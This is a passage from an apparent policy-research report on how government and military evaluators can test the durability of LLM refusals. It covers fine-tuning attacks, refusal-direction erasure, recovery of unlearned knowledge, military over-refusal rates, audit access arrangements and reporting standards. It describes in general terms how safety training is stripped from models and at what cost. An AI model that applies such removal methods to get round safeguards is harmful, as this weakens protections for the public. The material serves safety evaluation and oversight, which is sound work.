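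Customers of a vendor's fine-tuning service can also combine fine-tuning with prompts. Pandey, Simko and colleagues warn in *Accidental Vulnerability* that fine-tuning on specialist data can unintentionally make a model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. A tester who examined prompts and fine-tuning separately would miss the combined effect. The vendor still holds the weights after the customer's job, so it can reapply the suppression. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that doing this after fine-tuning restored some of the suppression's effect with little computation. Someone with stolen weights would have no reason to do that, so a weight-level test leaves this protection out.

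### Whether prompts and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness

There is less evidence for refusals than for knowledge. Che and colleagues repeated their comparison on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of which other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on those eight, but not on the ninth, a helpful-only model that had few refusals to remove. With only nine models, the researchers found no clear correlation between how well prompt attacks worked and how well attacks that change the model worked.

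They also tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Fine-tuning did not generally do more damage than Cascade, although the two tended to succeed on the same models. Attackers of a hosted model can also hold conversations, so a tester who fine-tuned a model and then asked each question only once could underestimate what a customer might obtain over several turns.

All the models in both experiments were derived from a single 8-billion-parameter model, so larger models or other model families may behave differently. Success in restoring WMDP knowledge also only weakly predicted how the attacked models performed on the AI Security Institute's own biology evaluation.

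Che and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and changes to a model may work through different mechanisms, citing *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). That paper compares two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one using ten openly harmful examples and the other the separate set of ten from Qi and colleagues. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness score from about 1 to about 4.5 out of 5, but they changed the model in different ways.

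Leong and colleagues divided a refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at each layer. In the original model, the classifiers worked well from about the 14th layer onwards. After training on openly harmful examples, their accuracy dropped sharply beyond the 19th layer, so the signal of harm no longer reached the end of the network properly. The other attack left the signal almost intact but produced equally harmful answers.

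Both attacks also damaged the last stage. Even when the researchers started an answer with as many as 50 tokens of a refusal, the attacked models produced unsafe text about half as often as they did without it.

Two attacks with the same harmfulness score can therefore exploit different weaknesses, and fixing one may leave the other. Leong and colleagues compared fine-tuning attacks only with each other, so their results make it plausible that prompts and fine-tuning also differ but don't show by how much. After both attacks, the classifiers could still detect harmful requests in the middle layers, so a vendor could use them to monitor the fine-tuned models it hosts for customers.

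There is some theoretical reason to expect a connection between the two kinds of weakness. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*. A change to the weights, δ<sub>W</sub>, and a change to the input, δ<sub>x</sub>, have the same effect on the layer's output whenever

$$(W+\delta_W)\,x = W\,(x+\delta_x)$$

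The rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer. A model that stays safe under every weight change up to a certain size therefore also stays safe under every input change that one of those weight changes could imitate.

The argument does not hold in reverse, because a model that fails under some change to its weights might still resist every prompt if no prompt has the same effect. The paper presents the argument as a heuristic and notes that it relies on small changes, whereas replacing one token with another can be a large change. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* offers some practical support for the connection. It reports that one kind of training designed to stop small weight changes from restoring knowledge also helps against prompt attacks.

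No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full comparison on other models. Hossain and colleagues covered more model families and more kinds of tampering, but did not test whether the results predict how well prompt attacks succeed. *Beyond Forgetting* confirms that fine-tuning and pruning can restore suppressed knowledge almost completely, and adds that attacks aimed at biology can also restore knowledge of cybersecurity. These papers strengthen the finding that suppressed knowledge is easy to recover, but the claim that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks can do still rests mainly on one family of small models.

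### Which questions a weight-level test answers

For a hosted model, reassuring results from a weight-level test are more useful than worrying ones. If skilled testers can train a model freely and still can't get it to help with a dangerous task, customers with fewer options probably can't either. If the testers succeed, only a test of the service itself can show whether customers could do the same.

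A test on the bare weights could instead understate the risk if the service adds abilities as well as restrictions. Many hosted models can search the web, and so can look up some of what they never learned. Casper and colleagues know of no study that has directly tested whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject use search less well than models that have it, so testers can't yet adjust their results for the effect of search. They would have to test the model with the same tools that customers get.

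A weight-level test is the best way to find out whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge or only hidden it. Circuit breaking looked almost perfect when tested with prompts, which recovered only two points, but changing the model recovered 40. A vendor that knows the information is still there can decide how much to spend on filters and on guarding the weights. A government can use the same result to judge what a thief would gain, and the result remains relevant if the vendor later opens a fine-tuning service or publishes the model.

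## How can a government or military evaluator obtain a valid estimate?

To get a valid estimate, the evaluator first has to decide who might try to remove the model's refusals. The evaluator then needs at least as much access to the model as that attacker would have, or must limit the claim to what their own access can support. A government can often negotiate access that ordinary customers can't buy, but unless it holds the weights, it must rely on the vendor to confirm some facts.

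### Matching the test to the deployment

| Deployment | Threat model | Test that fits | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model without fine-tuning | Customers who can only write prompts, over many turns and with the service's tools | Prompt attacks on the live service, with its filters on | Testers with a stated budget did or didn't get harmful answers from this version of the service |
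| Hosted model with fine-tuning | Customers who can also upload examples, including honest ones who weaken refusals by accident | Fine-tuning jobs through the service, then prompt attacks on the resulting models | After a success, an upper limit on what removal costs a customer. After a failure, only that these attacks failed on these dates |
| Weights on the customer's systems | An insider or thief who copies the files, or an enemy who captures the equipment | Direct attacks on a copy of the installed version, plus a separate test of the security around it | After a success, an upper limit on the cost of removal for whoever gets the files, but not the chance that they get them |
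| Open weights | Anyone, using any method, with no deadline | Direct attacks by several methods, including training that adds missing knowledge | After a success, an upper limit on the cost of removal, with an estimate of how capable the altered model would be |

When the customer holds the weights, the evaluator should attack the installed version. Organisations often compress a model to fit cheaper hardware, and the compressed version may respond differently to fine-tuning. The vendor's filters and monitoring may also be missing, especially on a network with no internet connection.

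One purchase can fall into several rows. An army might use a hosted model at headquarters and install the same model on equipment in the field. A vendor can also move a model from one row to another. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted model. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A test that covered only what customers could do through the hosted service would have been out of date within a week.

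### Access short of the weights

Casper and colleagues noted in their paper on audits that, as of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box access. As a compromise, they propose de facto white-box access through an interface that keeps the weights on the vendor's servers. For a removal test, this is nearly as good as having the weights, because the auditor can choose the data, training method and settings, and can also erase the refusal direction.

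Such an interface is hard to build securely. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor who obtains the products of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the weights, whereas sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. The vendor will therefore want to refuse some requests, and they suggest a procedure for settling these disputes. A removal report should list any refused requests, because a refused attack might have worked.

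The paper also describes a version in which auditors get full access to a mock model, develop their tests on it, and then submit those tests to be run on the real model. That would suit many audits, but it's risky for a removal test because the best settings differ between models. The auditor would need to search for settings on the real model as well.

Auditors could instead be given full access in a secure room at the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They argue that auditors bound by confidentiality rules may be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. On-site auditors could also use the developer's fine-tuning code and settings, which can take weeks or months of testing to get right.

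Whether the auditor uses the interface or the secure room, they still have to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the vendor deploys. Comparing sample answers from the tested and deployed models would help. On site, the auditor could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file and check it again later. This would reveal any change to the file, but not whether customers are using the model it contains.

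A vendor that won't allow any of this might agree to run the training itself, using the data, method, settings and number of runs that the evaluator specifies. The evaluator also wouldn't need its own hardware for the training, which matters for very large models. But the search becomes slow because each change has to go through the vendor, and the evaluator has to trust that the vendor's engineers followed the specification and reported every run.

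The evaluator can check whether the vendor follows the fine-tuning specification by asking the vendor to run it on an open model, then repeating the job on the evaluator's own hardware. If the results differ by more than the usual variation between runs, something in the vendor's process doesn't match the specification. The evaluator should also keep the test questions secret until training is over. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

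Switching off data screening for approved testers is probably the easiest concession for a vendor that already sells fine-tuning. The vendor would also have to switch off the safety test after training and the filters on answers, which would otherwise hide some results. Fixed training settings would still affect the results, and this matters most for a model with a special defence. The evaluator can check that the screening is off by submitting an openly harmful file, but can't easily tell whether the vendor is adding its own safety examples to the data.

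Vendors can also supply a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The evaluator can then measure what the model can do without first having to remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by prompting. But testing a helpful-only model doesn't show how hard the refusals are to remove. If one model loses its refusals after training on ten examples and an equally capable model loses them after ten thousand, their helpful-only versions will get the same scores.

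An attacker's altered model may also be less capable than the vendor's helpful-only version if the fine-tuning was crude, or more capable if it was trained on specialist data. The evaluator should ask how the vendor made the helpful-only version and which safeguards it still has. In the assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI ran the American closed models with "system-level safeguards disabled" to reduce refusals, but switching off filters around a model doesn't necessarily remove the refusals trained into its weights.

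If the vendor offers nothing, an evaluator can still attack similar open models. Attacks succeeded on all 21 open models in TamperBench. If *n* out of *n* models fail, the largest share of resistant models consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is about 13% for 21 models. This would be a fair estimate of the chance that a closed model resists only if that model were a random draw from the same population, and it isn't. A closed model may be much larger and newer, and may have a defence that no open model has. The result is still useful as a starting estimate, which a test on the real model can then revise.

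### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can attack its own model and publish the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. They combined public and internal biology datasets, and had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites containing the solutions.

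OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Extra training methods and repeated sampling within each task added at most four percentage points.

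The cybersecurity results also show why evaluators need to measure refusals first. The released version of gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't improve its scores. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, took part in four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. The paper also thanks SecureBio and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for feedback. Outsiders therefore had some influence on the study and helped measure its results, but OpenAI designed and ran the attack.

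Some of the study's weaknesses make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with open models that hadn't been fine-tuned in the same way and would probably have scored higher if they had. Other weaknesses have the opposite effect. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. A patient attacker might use more data and better tools, and might restore those documents.

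The harder problem is OpenAI's conflict of interest. The company trained the model, chose most of the tests, ran the attack, set the threshold and then decided, partly based on the study, whether to release the weights. The results may still be correct, but they support the release, and readers can't check how hard the company tried to make the attack succeed. The law addresses a similar conflict in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues note that American auditors must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and meet the independence rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

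The study is also an incomplete measure of how easily the refusals can be removed. Its main text does not report how many examples or updates the removal stage used, or what it cost. The study shows that OpenAI's engineers could remove the refusals without much difficulty, but not the minimum effort required. Anyone can now measure that minimum for gpt-oss because its weights are public. If OpenAI published the same kind of study for a closed model, outsiders could not measure it.

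### What official testers do

UK AISI tests hosted and open models differently. For hosted systems, it searches for prompts that get past the safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards had improved but that testers could still bypass those of every system they examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (December 2025). For open models, it has tested defences by changing the weights. It was a partner in *Deep Ignorance*, and the University of Oxford's announcement of the results (2025) gives the number of steps and tokens in the attack, so readers can judge whether a real attacker could go further.

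CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and all the major American developers had agreed to give it access to models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements are voluntary. NIST (2026) said that they allow testing in classified settings and that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This access is good for measuring dangerous abilities, but if a model arrives with its safeguards already removed, CAISI can't measure how easily someone else could remove them.

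CAISI keeps the two questions separate in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) found that the model seemed more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) than other Chinese open models it had tested. It added that this result covered only prompts, and that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards however well the model resists jailbreaks. A buyer who read only the first finding might have thought GLM-5.2 was safe for anyone to run.

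Less of this work may be public in future. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared the following month, so the halt was either short or incomplete.

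The government also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). There is therefore no public evidence about whether the framework includes fine-tuning attacks or what access it gives testers.

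The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says that the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that don't follow the code must still comply with the Act in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

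The chapter also requires outside evaluators to test these models, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company can claim an exemption if it can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This account is second-hand, so a company or regulator would need to check the chapter itself. If it is right, the second exemption needs care when the concern is how easily safety training can be removed, because two models can perform alike on benchmarks and still lose their refusals at different rates, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 did under the same settings.

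### When the armed forces want fewer refusals

Soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons, violence and terrorist tactics, but most commercial models may refuse to answer them. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models are unsuitable.

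One test consists of 221 realistic, common questions written by US Army veterans, including one who spent 20 years in the Special Forces. Among 31 public models, the share of questions answered ranged from 66.7% for DeepSeek-R1 to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The gpt-oss models answered about 3%. These rates would be much higher on a random sample of soldiers' questions, because the veterans chose questions that a model would probably refuse.

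FitzGerald and colleagues distinguish between refusals, vague deflections, claims to lack the information, and empty replies. They suspect that filters outside the model caused the empty replies, which a vendor could switch off for a military customer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave empty replies to 12.8% of the veterans' questions. Counting those as refusals would have made the model's training look more restrictive than it was.

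When the team scored replies with only a language model as the judge, the judge often marked full answers as refusals, apparently because the military content triggered its own safety training. The team fixed this by first searching each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and sending the judge only the replies that contained one. As a result, an evasive reply without any of those phrases counts as an answer. Three different judges agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but the team had not yet compared their verdicts with human ones.

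The results also depended heavily on the model's settings and the choice of questions. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, answered 58.1% of the veterans' questions with reasoning turned off and only 16.6% with it on. With reasoning off, it answered only 13.9% of a second set of questions, written by another language model. An evaluator who tests with different questions or settings from those the unit will use could recommend buying the wrong model.

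FitzGerald and colleagues then tried to remove the refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, a military model based on gpt-oss-20b, by erasing the refusal direction. Software tried 10,000 combinations of settings, and the table shows several of the resulting versions. The "general harmful requests" are non-military requests that the software used to guide its search. The last two columns are averages relative to the original model.

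| Veterans' questions answered | General harmful requests refused | Change on military tasks | Change on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original) | – | – | – |
| 29.6% | 87% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 88.2% | 40% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | 4% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The first two-thirds of the refusals could be removed with little loss of ability, but removing the rest made the model considerably less capable. No version answered more than 93.1% of the veterans' questions, and the most strongly edited versions were much less capable and answered fewer of them. In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center on terrorist misuse, Hadley similarly warns that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and can often degrade them.

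These losses are larger than the ones Arditi and colleagues found in 2024, and their size depends on the test. The version that answered 93.1% of the questions lost 7.8% on MMLU-Pro, so it would pass the 10% limit that TamperBench uses. It would fail the same limit on military tasks, where it lost 14.3%. Losses also varied by military subject, with a drop of 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. A defence evaluator therefore needs capability tests drawn from the work the model will do.

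OpenAI's researchers removed nearly all the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model by training it further. Erasing the refusal direction from a relative of the smaller gpt-oss model left many refusals in place. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models, questions and tests all differed. Still, a refusal rate that stays high after an attack may reflect the attacker's method more than the model. A tester who had only tried erasing the refusal direction could have concluded, probably wrongly, that the gpt-oss family's remaining refusals were hard to remove.

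FitzGerald and colleagues regard the edit as a stopgap. They would rather train a military model from an earlier stage, leaving out the examples that teach it to refuse legitimate military questions but keeping other safety behaviour, for instance on harassment or the disclosure of personal information. Erasing the refusal direction isn't that selective. By the time the model answered 93.1% of the military questions, it refused only 10% of the general harmful requests. A buyer who commissions such a change should measure both rates, since a model that gives more useful answers may also have lost refusals that the buyer wanted to keep.

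Vendors don't always agree to loosen their restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The dispute was over policy, and nobody seems to have published refusal rates in connection with it, so it isn't evidence of how the models behave.

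A defence buyer who wants fewer refusals still has reason to find out who else could remove them. If an enemy can download the same base model and strip its refusals for a few dollars, the refusals restrict hardly anyone but the buyer's own staff. If removal takes scarce data or skill, it may be worth keeping a commercial model's safeguards in versions that go to contractors or allies.

Once the vendor has removed the refusals from the buyer's own military version, a thief has none left to remove, so the effort required is zero. Protection then has to come from guarding the files, limiting who can use the model, and recording what they ask. FitzGerald and colleagues say that such models need state-of-the-art security even if developers train them only on public, unclassified data. An evaluator would therefore test the access controls and the physical security of the equipment, and use a capability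 test to estimate what a thief would gain.

### What a report has to disclose

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the model. Some details of a removal test could help attackers, so the evaluator may have to keep the examples and exact settings in a restricted annex. The public version can nearly always include the items below, in general terms if necessary.

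| Item | What to state | How leaving it out could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name, test dates, system prompt, reasoning setting and any compression | Readers might apply the result to a newer model, or to the same model running differently |
| Access | What the testers could run, what the vendor ran for them, and which filters were on | A failed attack through a service could pass for a failed attack on the weights |
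| Settings | The kind and number of examples, the training method, the number of updates, and any settings the vendor kept secret | Weak training could look like durable refusals |
| Rejected jobs | How many files the vendor rejected, how many finished models it withheld, and how many replies came back empty | The average would cover only the attacks that the vendor let through |
| Budget | All attempts, including failures, with the computing, money, staff hours and skills they took | The cost of the winning run would hide the cost of finding it |
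| Capability after the attack | Scores before and after, on general tests and on tests of the intended work | A broken model could count as a successful removal |

For EdgeRunner 20B, the budget would include all 10,000 trials, not just the selected edit, though others could skip the search if someone published the settings.

The report should also name the set of harmful requests, describe the judge, and give the spread across repeated runs. If the vendor paid for the test, chose the testers or could veto publication, the report should say so.

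A public finding about an invented model might read: "Between 3 and 14 March, two testers ran 24 fine-tuning jobs on this version through the vendor's service, with data screening switched off. The vendor did not disclose its learning rate and withheld two finished models. In the most effective attack, training on 50 harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate from 2% to between 58% and 64% in three runs, and lowered capability by 3%." A reader could conclude that someone who has the weights and can repeat the vendor's training would need at most 50 examples to get a similar result. The two withheld models may have been more harmful, and the test does not rule out an attack that takes less effort.
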